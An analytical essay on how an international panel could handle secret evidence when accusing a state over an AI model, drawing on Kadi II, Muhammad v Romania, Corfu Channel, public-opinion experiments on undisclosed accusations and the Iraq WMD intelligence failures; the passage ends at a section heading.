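In *Yassin Abdullah Kadi, Re* (2013), usually known as Kadi II, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an authority imposing sanctions must give the accused at least the summary of reasons, hear his reply and examine it impartially. If he goes to court, the authority must show that its reasons are well founded, and he doesn't have to disprove them. The authority need not produce all its evidence, but it cannot cite secrecy as a reason to withhold evidence from the judges.

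The judges then decide whether security really prevents disclosure to the accused. If it doesn't, and the authority still refuses to disclose the evidence, they ignore that evidence. If security does prevent disclosure, they may let him have a summary, and they must consider whether the evidence should carry less weight because he could not comment on it.

The UN's summary gave five reasons. The judges found one too vague, because it accused Kadi of owning Albanian firms that had passed money to extremists but didn't name the firms or the extremists or give a date. The other four were specific enough to answer, and he answered them in detail. One was that his charity, the Muwafaq Foundation, had joined al-Qaeda in June 2001. He produced documents to show that it had stopped operating by 1998. The Commission replied that it could still have joined, since it continued to exist in law. Another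 reason was that planning for an attack in Saudi Arabia might have taken place at a Bosnian bank in which he held shares. He sent auditors' reports and pointed out that the Saudi authorities had never questioned him about it.

The Commission had no evidence to set against this except the summary itself, as European Sanctions' *The ECJ’s judgment in Kadi II* (2013) points out. The judges did not blame it for failing to disclose what it had never had. They simply could not confirm any of the four reasons, so the freeze fell. (The UN committee had taken Kadi off its own list the year before.)

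The same could happen to an AI breach finding. Suppose a treaty body publishes a two-paragraph finding against a developer, and the EU freezes the developer's assets because of it. The developer could challenge the freeze in court, as Kadi did, and would have a good chance of winning if the treaty body refused to show its evidence even to the judges. A treaty body that wants its member states to impose sanctions therefore needs to give them enough evidence to defend those sanctions in their own courts.

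### Muhammad and the safeguards that offset secrecy

Kadi at least had a summary to answer, but Adeel and Ramzan Muhammad, two Pakistani students in Romania, did not. On the evening of 4 December 2012, police summoned them to appear in court in Bucharest at nine the next morning. They travelled overnight. Through an interpreter they learned that the prosecutor's application cited legal provisions by number but described no conduct. Only the judge could read the evidence. When they asked for a lawyer, the court replied that they should have asked earlier in the hearing. That same day it declared them undesirable for 15 years and ordered their detention pending deportation. The next day the intelligence service issued a press release with more detail about the accusations than the students had heard in court.

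In *Muhammad and Muhammad v. Romania* (2020), the European Court of Human Rights found by fourteen votes to three that Romania had violated the rights of two students. The court asked whether an independent authority had examined the need for secrecy, and then whether other safeguards made up for what the students did not know. Those safeguards have to be stronger the less the accused know and the more they stand to lose.

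Several measures can count as safeguards. The authorities can tell the accused the substance of the accusation, explain the procedure, or allow them a lawyer who has access to the secret file. An independent body can check the evidence and overturn the decision. The court did not make any one of these compulsory.

Romania did badly on almost all of them. The students' lawyers on appeal had no security certificates, and getting one took longer than such proceedings normally lasted. The government's strongest argument was that senior, independent judges had decided the case after seeing classified evidence. The Strasbourg court called this a very weighty safeguard but found it insufficient, because nothing in the judgments showed that the judges had checked whether the evidence was credible. If an AI panel's chemists had repeated a test, the panel would therefore benefit from describing how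 they did it, even if it could not publish the chemistry.

### When the accused is a state

All these rulings rest on the rights of people and, in many respects, companies. A state has no human right to a fair trial, so its claim to a proper hearing rests on the equality of the parties before an international court, which lawyers derive partly from the legal equality of sovereign states. The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, relied on this principle in 2014, when it ordered Australia to keep sealed the documents that Australian agents had seized from a lawyer for Timor-Leste.

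A state before the ICJ has one advantage over a detainee before SIAC. The ICJ's statute entitles each side to a copy of every document the other produces, so an accuser can't rely on evidence without showing it to the accused. But the court can do little about documents that a state refuses to produce, beyond asking for them and noting the refusal.

In the Corfu Channel case, Britain sued Albania after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946 and more than forty sailors died. Albania replied that the warships had violated its sovereignty by coming as a show of force. The court asked Britain for the ships' orders, which might have settled that point. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about the orders.

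In its April 1949 judgment, the court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the events themselves showed. It looked at how the ships had sailed, noted that their guns had been in the normal peacetime position, and found the passage lawful. The court was similarly reluctant to press Serbia for censored documents in the Bosnian genocide case, decided in 2007.

Corfu Channel is a poor precedent for an accuser who wants to rely on secret evidence. Britain withheld orders that might have helped Albania, but it did not ask the court to condemn Albania on evidence that Albania could not see. The ruling suggests that a state can keep a secret without automatically losing its case, but it does not support using secret evidence to prove a breach.

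The court could not establish who had laid the mines, but it inferred, without direct proof, that nobody could have done so without Albania's knowledge, partly because experts had tested what lookouts on the shore could see. It reasoned that when one state alone controls the place where something happened, its accuser may rely more freely on inference, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. An AI panel could reason in the same way about a state that alone controls a model and won't let anyone test it. The panel would still need other facts pointing to a breach, because a state might also refuse testing to protect its developers' commercial secrets.

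The European safeguards are harder to transfer. A special advocate needs a security clearance, and no neutral authority issues one. The accuser would be unlikely to clear a lawyer chosen by the accused state, which would not trust a lawyer its accuser had cleared. An AI panel also might not have a higher court, as Romania's judges did, to notice that it had trusted the secret file too readily.

On the other hand, an accused state usually needs less help than an accused individual, because it has its own lawyers and scientists. It also can't lose its liberty, and A and Others was strict mainly because liberty was at stake. Sanctions affect a state's people and companies, but a ban on one model is a much lighter penalty than three years in prison.

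### A fixed minimum or a balance

In a separate opinion in the European Court of Human Rights case, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque agreed that Romania had violated the students' rights, but thought the majority had made those rights too easy to limit. The majority called the facts behind an expulsion essential to contesting it, he wrote, yet let other safeguards take their place, so governments could choose from a "menu à la carte". He would have found a violation as soon as it was clear that Romania had given the students no facts and no documents. He also warned that judges who routinely handle secret government submissions can come to accept them uncritically, even in good faith.

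Stein, in *In Search of “Red Lines” in the ECtHR's Jurisprudence*, makes the more practical complaint that case-by-case balancing gives lawmakers no clear idea of what they must do. Her red lines are minimum standards for a fair trial and have nothing to do with AI. Some campaigners reject secret evidence altogether. JUSTICE called for an end to it in 2009, and Amnesty International, in *European Court verdict strikes a blow to decisions based on secret evidence*, asked courts to stop using classified evidence to accuse people of wrongdoing.

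Supporters of balancing reply that a strict rule can also be unjust. In 2011 the UK Supreme Court allowed closed evidence in an employment dispute over security vetting at the Home Office. According to Employment Cases Update's *Home Office v Tariq* (2011), the judges asked whether the secrecy was necessary and the safeguards sufficient. They feared that without closed evidence, the government would routinely have to pay off bad claims, or courts would have to refuse to hear claims at all.

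War-crimes courts have a similar difficulty. Waters (2024), in *But You Must Not Pronounce the Names*, argues that states would not cooperate with these courts and witnesses would not testify without secrecy, although people trust evidence less when a court hears it in secret. Waters is writing about trials of individuals, but a treaty body that depended on governments for intelligence would have the same trouble getting it if it could not keep it secret.

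European countries differ on the use of secret evidence. Bigo, Carrera and colleagues (2015), in *National Security and Secret Evidence in Legislation and before the Courts*, compared seven countries and found that Germany, Italy and Spain did not let security outweigh the rights of the defence. Of the seven, only Britain and the Netherlands had laws that formally allowed intelligence material as secret evidence. But courts in Germany and Spain could keep some evidence from a party by indirect means, despite their firm constitutional rules.

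EU competition law offers a workable compromise. When the Commission accuses companies of fixing prices, it often relies on documents from their rivals, who want to protect business secrets. *EU asylum procedures and the right to an effective remedy* (Reneman, 2013) explains that the courts exclude any incriminating document the Commission has not shown to the accused company, then ask whether the remaining evidence is enough. But the Commission may use a secret source as a lead. In a case against the company BPB, an anonymous informant had helped trigger the investigation. The court saw no unfairness in withholding the information, because no charge relied on it alone.

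For accusations between states, a fixed minimum of disclosure seems the better rule, at least for the allegation itself. Balancing security against disclosure works only if both sides trust whoever does it, and rival governments are unlikely to trust the same panel as readily as a detainee's lawyers trust a British judge. Once the accused state has a proper gist of the allegation, the panel can use balancing for the supporting details and sources. A and Others set roughly this rule for detainees.

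### The transcript under each rule

Under a fixed minimum, the panel in the chemistry case would have to tell the accused state which version of the model the testers used, when and how they accessed it, what class of weapon they asked about, and that the model had corrected a failed step. These details are about as precise as the allegation about the training camp, and they would let the developer check its own logs and model.

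The accused state still could not answer the decisive claim, that the correction works and goes beyond the textbooks. It would be like the man who knew about the money in his account but had not seen the alleged link to terrorism. Somebody on its side would therefore have to read the chemistry. The panel could let the state's own chemists do this at a closed hearing. The state already has the model, so this would often add little danger, and the state would not need a special advocate.

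A panel that preferred balancing could withhold the chemistry from the accused and rely on its own chemists and a special advocate. It might have good reason to, for example if it suspected that the accused state wanted the weapon. But the advocate could not ask the developer whether the "correction" came from a published paper, and would need an independent chemist to have any chance of finding out. The panel would therefore have to treat its evidence as weaker.

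The choice is harder if the date and version name might identify the employee who supplied the transcript. Under a balancing rule, the panel could tell the accused only that an unreleased model had given help with a chemical weapon sometime in the spring. The accused could do little more than deny it, and if the panel still found a breach, its finding would rest on a case that nobody who knew the model had been able to test.

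Under a fixed minimum of disclosure, the accuser could treat the transcript as the Commission treated its informant, as a reason to look for evidence it can show. If the developer later released the model, testers could ask it the same questions. If the developer never released it and the accuser had no other proof, the panel could not find a breach, even though the state might well be guilty.

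## Do people believe an accusation when they cannot see the evidence?

Even a generous disclosure rule gives a summary of the evidence, and perhaps the chemical details, to the accused state but not to the public. Voters in a neutral country would learn little more than who had accused whom, and of what. Political scientists have tested how people react to accusations roughly like this, mostly about war crimes and armed or online attacks. They give randomly chosen groups slightly different versions of the same story and compare their answers.

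### One charge from two accusers

The most useful test was run in India, Indonesia, South Africa and Turkey. These countries side firmly with neither the West nor its rivals, so they resemble the third parties that a breach finding would have to persuade. For the working paper *Persuasion and Backlash from International Law in Global Swing States*, Chaudoin and Lim (2025) surveyed 6,742 people there in October 2024, about 1,700 per country. Everyone read that Russia had invaded Ukraine in 2022. One group read nothing else. A second group also read that the United States had accused Russian leaders of war crimes during the invasion. A third read the same accusation, but from the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for such crimes. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely it was that Russian leaders had committed war crimes.

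The survey showed them no evidence. (The court's real case is partly secret too. When it announced a warrant for President Putin's arrest in March 2023, it kept the warrant itself secret to protect victims and witnesses.)

Over the whole sample, the American accusation slightly lowered belief in Russia's guilt, and the court's accusation made almost no difference. But belief moved in opposite directions in different groups. Chaudoin and Lim first asked people how likely they thought it was that Russia had broken the laws of war, and how much they trusted each accuser. They split the respondents at the middle of their own country's answers to each question. The table shows each group's change in belief, in points, compared with similar people who read no accusation.

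| Respondents' earlier views | ICC accuses | United States accuses |
|---|---|---|
| Doubted Russia's guilt, trusted the accuser | +2.8 | −0.3 |
| Doubted Russia's guilt, distrusted the accuser | −0.8 | −3.2 |
| Believed in Russia's guilt, trusted the accuser | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Believed in Russia's guilt, distrusted the accuser | −3.0 | −4.4 |

The doubters who trusted the court moved from about 62 to 65. On its own, this is weak evidence of persuasion, because a shift that large would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time if the accusation had no effect. There is much stronger evidence that these doubters responded differently from the believers who distrusted the court. The doubters also became more willing to support military and non-military aid to Ukraine, by about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale. Accusations from the United States persuaded none of the four groups, including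 the people who trusted it.

It may seem odd that an accusation could make anyone less sure of guilt. Chaudoin and Lim explain it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new information. Let *p* be the listener's earlier estimate that the accused is guilty, and *q* the share of the time they expect this accuser to be right. After the accusation, the estimate becomes

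pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)).

Someone who thinks there is a 30 percent chance of guilt, and expects the accuser to be right 80 percent of the time, will raise that estimate to 63 percent after hearing the accusation. Someone who starts at 70 percent but expects the accuser to be right only 30 percent of the time will drop to 50 percent, because they treat the accusation as evidence of innocence. If a listener expects the accuser to be right half the time, the accusation changes nothing.

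The survey fits this model only loosely. Indian respondents' trust in the United States averaged 68 out of 100, so some of those the researchers counted as distrustful probably still expected it to be right more often than not. Under the formula, they should have moved towards believing the accused was guilty. The model also doesn't explain why people who trusted the United States ignored what it said. They may already have heard the American view of the war many times.

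The accusations also changed how much people trusted the accusers. On a 100-point scale, trust in the court rose by about 1.8 points after it accused Russia, while trust in the United States fell by about 1.5 after it made the same accusation. If this happens each time, a distrusted government becomes less persuasive with each accusation. The State Department's cable telling embassies to publicise the distillation allegations could then have lowered trust further in a country like Turkey, where average trust in the United States was 36.

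Chaudoin and Lim's model had not predicted that the already trusted court would gain more trust than the United States. They suggest, but did not test, that people may assume a court has investigated and weighed evidence before it makes an accusation, and may not assume this of a government. A court and a superpower also differ in many other ways, including what each might gain from the accusation. Chaudoin and Lim cite work by Cohen and Powers, which found that accusations from the wronged country had weak effects because people thought them less credible.

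A new AI panel shouldn't expect to have the ICC's advantage. However, an accusation about AI could shift people's opinions further, in either direction. People in these four countries had had more than two years to make up their minds about Russia, while few people have a settled opinion on whether a particular model helps with chemical weapons.

### Black boxes and secret labels

The best experiment on what happens when the same accuser discloses more or less evidence concerns an air crash. In 1996 TWA Flight 800 exploded shortly after leaving New York, killing all 230 people on board. Investigators blamed vapour in a fuel tank. A persistent theory holds that the US Navy shot the plane down by accident and the government covered it up.

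Nyhan, Dickinson and colleagues (2021), in *Classified or Coverup?*, recruited 2,524 Americans in 2014 through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. One group read three official documents supporting the fuel-tank explanation. Another read the same documents with black boxes that seemed to hide words. The boxes covered only blank space, so both groups read the same text. A control group read old recipes.

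Among people who read recipes, 26 percent leaned towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 18 percent of those who read the clean documents and 24 percent of those who read the documents with boxes. The evidence persuaded some people, but the appearance of secrecy undid most of that effect. People inclined to believe in conspiracies did not react more strongly to the boxes than others did.

A likely objection is that the documents gave no reason for the boxes. In 2015 the researchers repeated the experiment with 2,515 new participants and told readers of the blacked-out version that the government was protecting aviation safety and national security. In the control group, 29 percent leaned towards the conspiracy theory, compared with 20 percent of those who read documents without boxes and 24 percent of those who saw boxes. The gap between the two versions shrank from six points to four,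 but this is weak evidence that the explanation helped, because the two experiments used different participants and were more than a year apart.

The participants were Mechanical Turk users, who are younger than Americans in general, and few were Republicans. The larger problem is that the government was clearing itself and also choosing what to black out. In a breach finding, the accuser or a panel would choose what to black out, and the suspect would be someone else. Readers might still conclude that whoever blacked out the text has something to hide, which would help the accused. But in the chemistry case, they might also take the redactions as a sign that the model really had produced something dangerous.

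There is some evidence that secrecy can make information more believable. *The Secrecy Heuristic* reports three experiments on American foreign policy in which people took secrecy as a sign of quality. In one, they gave secret information more weight than public information when they made recommendations about foreign political candidates. In another, which the researchers described in The New York Times article *Do You Wanna Know a Secret?*, people read two real policy papers from 1995, one from the State Department and one from the National Security Council, about intervening to stop a sale of fighter jets between foreign countries. They rated the same information as more accurate and reliable when it was labeled secret.

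These results are compatible with the plane crash study, because the participants could read the secret papers in full. Someone who reads a document marked secret may feel privileged to see it. The participants were therefore closer to the position of an allied official at a private briefing than to that of a voter who learns only that a transcript exists.

Governments can also hint at secrets without releasing them. *Unnamed but Reassuring* (2024) argues from two nationally representative survey experiments that comments from unnamed officials can increase support for using force, because people take the comments as a sign that the policy will succeed. If so, an accuser might gain support at home by anonymously briefing reporters about a transcript that nobody outside the government has read.

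### Secrecy and success

Other experiments test whether people mind secrecy at all. For *Why So Secretive?*, Myrick ran three surveys of 1,000 American adults each in November 2018. Participants read about an imaginary foreign crisis, such as a revolt against a dictator, in which the US government helped the rebels. In some versions the government told the American public about the operation, and in others it kept the operation completely secret. Participants rated the decision from 1 to 7, then rated it again after learning whether the operation had succeeded.

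Before people knew how the operation had ended, secrecy lowered approval by about 0.6 points in the first two surveys and by 0.9 in the third, where military experts had said that secrecy would not affect the outcome. Once people knew the outcome, the penalty for secrecy shrank to between 0.2 and 0.5 points across the three surveys, while success raised approval by about 1.2. The effect of success was between 2.5 and 6.5 times as large as that of secrecy. Myrick concluded that Americans have only a weak preference for openness in foreign policy.

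This offers only limited encouragement to an adjudicator that keeps its evidence secret. For a breach finding, the equivalent of success is later evidence that proves it right, but third parties have to decide about sanctions before that evidence appears. Their position is like that of Myrick's participants at the first rating, when secrecy reduced approval the most. Those participants were also judging their own government's actions, and did not have to believe anything about another country.

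Public tolerance of secrecy has limits. *Public Reactions to Secret Negotiations in International Politics* (Myrick, 2023) found that people generally disliked secret talks between governments and were least forgiving when the purpose was to avoid criticism at home. *Documents and democracy* (2025), another set of American survey experiments, found that mishandling classified documents reduced confidence in democratic institutions generally, as well as in the president.

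### Blame for an attack

As with a secret AI breach, outsiders can rarely check who was behind a cyberattack. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) found that when the culprit is uncertain, people rely on their existing political views of the suspected country. *Cheerleading in Cyberspace* tested whether endorsements from politicians, intelligence agencies or independent groups change Americans' confidence in such accusations. Its survey data showed polarization, particularly over how much of a threat Russia poses online. People may therefore judge an accusation without visible evidence mostly by what they already believed, as seems to have happened in the distillation dispute.

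People in the country that suffered an attack may also need less proof than everyone else. Pischedda, Cheon and Moller (2024), in *Can you have it both ways?*, argue that victims get angry and that anger makes people feel certain and eager to blame someone, while third parties with the same information are calmer and more doubtful. In December 2019 the researchers described a terrorist attack to 402 people, telling some that it happened in their own country and others that it happened elsewhere. They report that the results make their theory plausible. But they chose the sample size to detect a difference of about twenty percentage points between the two groups, so the study could easily have missed a modest one.

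For an AI breach, the gap between how the accuser's own public and other countries react would depend on whether anyone had been hurt. A laboratory transcript involves no victims, so it might leave the accuser's public as calm as any other. If a poisoner had used the model's advice, the evidence could entirely convince the accusing government's voters without persuading neutral countries.

The accused will also respond, and denials can influence even people who have seen evidence of guilt. *Denying the Obvious* reports three American experiments in which participants read about an attack by Iran or Qatar on US commercial ships in the Persian Gulf. All of them saw evidence that the country was responsible. Those who read that it denied the attack were less keen to escalate than those who read that it had claimed responsibility, partly because the denial made them less certain of its guilt.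 The experiments measured how much participants wanted to retaliate, so some may have believed the accusation and still welcomed the denial as a way to avoid a fight.

*Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2026) tested how the American public and an international sample of diplomatic elites reacted when a government answered accusations that it had broken international law. The government's replies generally reduced the wish to punish it, and the two groups reacted in similar ways. Rebuttals from international organisations weakened the effect of some replies, but they worked less well when the accused pleaded special circumstances or disputed what the law required. In the chemistry case, a panel could argue without secret evidence against the accused state's claim that its model was never "deployed". But if the state said that the advice came from a textbook, the panel could rebut it fully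 only by revealing the chemistry.

### Fair hearings and people who were not there

Outsiders who can't see the evidence might accept a finding because the procedure was fair. The idea comes from psychology. John Thibaut and Laurens Walker's *Procedural Justice* (1975) describes mock trials that compared two ways of hearing a dispute. In one, each side had its own lawyer present its case. In the other, an investigator working for the judge gathered the evidence. Participants were more satisfied with the first, even when they lost. Thibaut and Walker thought this was because it gave the parties control over what the judge heard.

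For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), Tom Tyler interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and spoke to 804 of them again a year later. Among those who had dealt with the police or the courts in between, fair treatment did more than a favourable result to maintain their belief that the authorities were legitimate. By fair treatment they meant things like having a chance to speak and dealing with polite, unbiased officials.

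People seem to like being heard even when it can't affect the decision. E. Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley found in 1990 that students who could comment on a work target only after an experimenter had set it thought the procedure was fairer than did students who could not comment at all. This should worry anyone designing an AI panel, because a hearing at which the accused state speaks at length about a charge it barely understands might make its delegates feel better treated but would do nothing to expose a mistake.

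The people in these studies were mostly individuals whose own case was at stake. States are different because, even if their delegates feel that a panel listened to them, their government still has to consider what it would lose by admitting a breach. The nearest evidence for states comes from trade negotiations. Cecilia Albin and Daniel Druckman found in *Procedures Matter* (2014) that negotiations which followed principles of procedural justice tended to produce more effective agreements. But an accused state can't refuse a verdict the way a government can refuse a trade deal it dislikes.

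The evidence on onlookers is disputed. James Gibson reported in 1989 that Americans' views about the fairness of an institution's procedures had little effect on whether they would accept a decision they disliked. Tyler and Kenneth Rasinski replied in 1991 that fairness worked indirectly, by making the institution seem legitimate and so making people more willing to accept its decisions. Both sides relied on survey answers collected at one time, which can't easily show whether people trust a court because they think it is fair or think it is fair because they already trust it.

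An experiment on the International Criminal Court (ICC) gives some reason for doubt. The court may act only when national courts have failed to, and its supporters often cite this limit to reassure critics. Zvobgo and Chaudoin (2022) presented that argument to 10,402 people in Georgia, Israel, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States, and found very limited evidence that it increased support for the court. The limit is weak because the ICC itself decides whether national courts have failed. An AI panel that announced it had checked its own need for secrecy might be offering similar reassurance.

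This does not rule out Chaudoin and Lim's guess that people gave the court credit for a careful process. The word "court" may be enough to remind people of what courts generally do, so a description of the rules may teach them little. If so, an AI body might gain more from looking and behaving like a court over several cases than from publishing its procedure.

### The missing experiment

Of these experiments, only the two by Nyhan and colleagues varied how much a source seemed to disclose while keeping the source and the visible text the same. Those two tested a government's defence of itself, and none of the experiments used an accusation about AI.

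A direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could tell people in several neutral countries that a named panel had found that a state's AI model gave working help with chemical weapons. Some participants would read only the finding. Others would also read a summary, a redacted transcript, or a statement that the accused state's own chemists had examined the full version. Further groups would read the same material attributed to a rival government. The comparison would show whether a distrusted accuser gains credibility by disclosing more. Chaudoin and Lim's survey can't show this because neither of its accusers disclosed any evidence.

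The researchers would also need to include the accused state's denial and ask the same people again weeks later. Most of these experiments measured opinions minutes after people read a short text, whereas a real finding would stay in the news long enough for both governments to repeat their claims many times.

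## What did the Iraq case of 2003 do to later claims?

People have had more than twenty years to react to the American and British accusations against Iraq, compared with minutes in an opinion experiment. In 2002 and 2003 both governments said that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons and trying to build a nuclear one. They published part of their evidence, kept the rest secret, and invaded in March 2003. Their own investigators then searched the country and found no stockpiles.

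The Iraq case resembles an AI breach finding more than most cases do, because it involved an agreed limit. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and any missile with a range over 150 kilometres. In November 2002 the Council gave Iraq a last chance to comply, and inspectors returned.

The Council never decided whether Iraq had taken that chance. Britain's attorney general advised that the inspectors' views would be highly significant. A week later his office asked the prime minister, Tony Blair, to confirm that Iraq was in further breach, and Blair's office replied the next day that this was his "unequivocal view". Neither letter mentioned the inspectors. The Iraq Inquiry, an official British investigation under Sir John Chilcot that reported in 2016, could not tell what grounds Blair had relied on.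 Blair had ruled on his own government's accusation while independent inspectors were still at work.

### Three exhibits

Blair's government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. In the foreword, Blair wrote that the intelligence had "established beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein was still producing chemical and biological weapons. He added that some would be "ready within 45 minutes of an order to use them", as The Herald quoted him. To give the dossier authority, officials wanted readers to see it as the work of the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which assesses secret reports for ministers.

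The United States presented its case to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. In *U.S. Secretary of State Colin Powell Addresses the U.N. Security Council*, Powell (2003) told the Council "I cannot tell you everything that we know" but promised that "solid sources" supported every statement. He played intercepted conversations and showed satellite photographs.

Powell also showed drawings of trucks, which American officials had based on sources' descriptions. He said Iraq had at least seven mobile factories for biological agents, on perhaps 18 trucks. According to Powell, his main source was a chemical engineer who had supervised one of the factories and was present when an accident killed twelve technicians, and three other sources supported the engineer's account.

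After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group looked for the alleged mobile biological weapons factories. It reported in *Biological Warfare* that it had found no equipment, sites or documents, and that everyone it suspected of involvement had denied it. Coalition forces had captured two suspicious trailers in 2003. The CIA's *Iraqi Mobile Biological Warfare Agent Production Plants* (2003) described the claim that they made hydrogen as a cover story, but the Survey Group concluded that they were almost certainly built only for that purpose.

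The engineer, codenamed Curveball, had made his story up. The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, written by a panel that President Bush appointed, found that he had supplied virtually all the American intelligence on the mobile factories. Powell's speech cited four sources, which made the claim sound well corroborated, but another of the four was a man whom American intelligence had officially discredited almost a year earlier. Doubts about Curveball had surfaced inside the agencies before the speech, but nobody passed them on to Powell, who was trying at the time to remove questionable material. Secrecy kept the Council from checking the sources, and Powell knew little more about their reliability than the Council did.

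Powell was more open about a second exhibit, aluminium tubes that Iraq had tried to buy. He said most American experts thought they were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium, while other experts and the Iraqis said they were for rockets. He then argued against the rocket explanation "as an old Army trooper", saying the tubes were more precise than American rockets of that type required. The Survey Group later concluded that rockets were the best explanation.

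Analysts could have reached that conclusion before the war. The tubes had the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. The WMD Commission found that analysts had concentrated on whether the tubes could work in a centrifuge and set aside the evidence that they suited rockets better. An AI panel could make a similar mistake if it found that a developer's computers could train a forbidden model but didn't consider whether the evidence better fit a permitted use.

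The third exhibit was a pair of satellite photographs of a munitions depot at Taji. In the first, Powell pointed out a security building and a decontamination truck as "sure signs" of chemical weapons. The second, he said, showed bunkers that the Iraqis had cleaned up before inspectors arrived. The Council could see this evidence, but Powell admitted that such pictures were hard for the average person to interpret and "hard for me". Its members still had to trust the analysts, much as voters who read a published chemistry transcript would have to trust experts to interpret it. The Survey Group found no substantial chemical stockpiles, and no credible sign that Iraq had resumed production after 1991.

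One accusation did hold up. Iraq had missiles that flew further than 150 kilometres, and Powell could support that claim with Iraq's own admissions as well as secret intelligence.

### A true denial that nobody believed

Iraq's representative had seven minutes to answer Powell's 90-minute speech. Two weeks later its ambassador and foreign minister, Aldouri and Sabri (2003), in *Letter from Iraq to the UN Secretary-General*, replied point by point. They objected that Iraq was being asked to "prove a negative" and that Powell should have taken his information to the inspectors. (Powell had said that the United States was giving them everything relevant that it could.)

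Some of their best answers were quotations from the inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had reported in January that the tubes seemed consistent with rockets. Hans Blix, who led the other UN inspection team, had pointed out that the Taji photographs were taken several weeks apart and that the movement of munitions "could just as easily have been a routine activity".

The letter was right on the main question, whether Iraq still had stockpiles or an active nuclear weapons programme. But it also falsely blamed Iran for Iraq's 1988 gas attack on the Kurds of Halabja. Iraq had also lied to inspectors before, hiding its biological weapons programme from them for four years after the Gulf War.

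Iraq had also destroyed much of the evidence that could have cleared it. In 1991 its leaders decided not to declare the biological programme, ordered officials to erase all evidence of it, and had the weapons destroyed in secret. The Survey Group judged that Iraq had destroyed at least 132 biological bombs, but could not rule out that up to 25 more remained undiscovered. Officials kept giving the UN information about the destruction that they knew was false, and admitted this only months after the invasion. Investigators could not fully account for the weapons even with free access to an occupied country, so Iraq had little chance of doing so before the invasion.

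A state accused over AI could end up in the same position. If it had trained a forbidden model, then changed its mind and quietly deleted the files, it could not later show that no copy survived, and a copy of a model is much easier to hide than a bomb. The problem is smaller when the accusation concerns a released model, because outsiders can test it.

The Iraqi letter also shows a limit to how much disclosure helps the accused. Powell named places, dates and equipment, which is more than many detainees get in a gist, and Iraq used the details to give answers that were often correct. But the governments it was answering had stopped treating its answers as evidence. The Iraq Inquiry found that British officials dismissed Iraq's denials as "further evidence of a strategy of denial". American analysts called the rocket explanation a cover story and took the failure to find weapons as a sign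 of how well Iraq hid them. The JIC and British policymakers never examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons.

### How the caveats were lost

The British dossier drew on intelligence that its own assessors considered thin. In March 2002 the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) described its knowledge of Iraq's arsenal as "sporadic and patchy", according to The Independent. In a blunter draft of 9 September, quoted by Salon (2004), the committee admitted that it knew "little about Iraq's CBW [chemical and biological weapons] work since late 1998". The published dossier omitted that sentence and included only a general remark that intelligence rarely gives a complete account, followed by an assurance that this intelligence added significantly to what the public already knew.

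The claims became stronger again within the dossier. Its main text said that Iraq had recently produced chemical and biological agents. In the foreword, Blair wrote of weapons rather than agents and presented the JIC's judgement as "beyond doubt". The Inquiry concluded that the intelligence had not established this beyond doubt, and said that it was not relying on hindsight. It also thought that Parliament and the public were unlikely to have distinguished between the foreword, which carried Blair's authority, and the rest of the dossier, which carried the JIC's. The foreword also included the 45-minute claim without explaining that the underlying report was about short-range battlefield munitions.

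The United States published its own intelligence in a similarly firm tone. The Carnegie Endowment noted that the public version of the 2002 US estimate reduced a serious dissent about the tubes to a remark that some "specialists" disagreed.

Some of the intelligence was withheld even from the people best able to judge it. On 11 September 2002, less than two weeks before the dossier was published, Britain's Secret Intelligence Service issued a new report that was used in it. The weapons experts in the Defence Intelligence Staff did not see the report, though some of them were already questioning the certainty of the draft dossier. The Inquiry said they should have seen it. An official review under Lord Butler found in 2004 that the report had led to a stronger statement on chemical weapons production than the intelligence justified. In September 2004 the service withdrew a significant proportion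 of the intelligence behind the dossier. An AI panel that keeps a transcript from its own chemists to protect a source would take the same risk.

Publication then made the judgements harder to revise. In December 2002 the JIC checked the truth of Iraq's declaration partly against the dossier's claims, so an honest declaration was bound to fail. Nobody formally reassessed the claims before the invasion, even after Blix reported on 7 March that Iraq was no longer stopping the inspectors from doing their work.

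The Inquiry recommended that governments keep assessing intelligence separate from arguing for a policy, and that an independent body check published assessments afterwards. It also called for more precise wording. The dossier had used "programme" both for a real effort to extend a missile's range and for nuclear activities that did not amount to a programme in any meaningful sense. "Capability" could easily be used as loosely in a finding about AI.

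### Deception or sincere error

People still disagree about whether the British government lied. *Report X Marks the Spot* (Herring and Robinson, 2014) argues that it deceived the public, mostly by omission and distortion rather than outright lies. The paper's evidence includes internal documents from the spring of 2002, when officials were drafting a paper on four countries. John Scarlett, who chaired the JIC, suggested covering only Iraq, partly because readers would then be less likely to notice that its weapons were "not that exceptional". A Foreign Office official proposed describing chemicals by the number of warheads they could fill instead of by weight, so that a layman would not notice that the estimate had fallen. The government adopted the first idea but not the second. A general who had helped gather the intelligence told the Inquiry that the purpose was "to make a case for war".

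The official inquiries mostly blamed error. Butler's committee found no evidence of deliberate distortion, though it thought the government had put too much weight on the intelligence, according to the Arms Control Association. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that Blair's office had improperly influenced the text, and did not question that he believed what he wrote. Some academics agree. Richard Aldrich, cited by Herring and Robinson, considers the exaggerations less important than the mistake most Western agencies made in thinking that Iraq had the weapons at all. In the United States, the WMD Commission found no political pressure on analysts and blamed poor intelligence and poor analysis.

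These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Blair and his officials could sincerely believe that Iraq had the weapons and still knowingly exaggerate how well the intelligence proved it. Herring and Robinson make a good case that they did exaggerate, and it doesn't depend on showing that anyone doubted the conclusion. People who are sure of a conclusion may feel that leaving out a caveat does no harm. So an AI body can't rely on its staff's sincerity to keep its published findings accurate. Somebody who has seen the secret file, and who doesn't care whether the finding persuades anyone, needs to compare it with the finding before publication.

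### Measuring the damage

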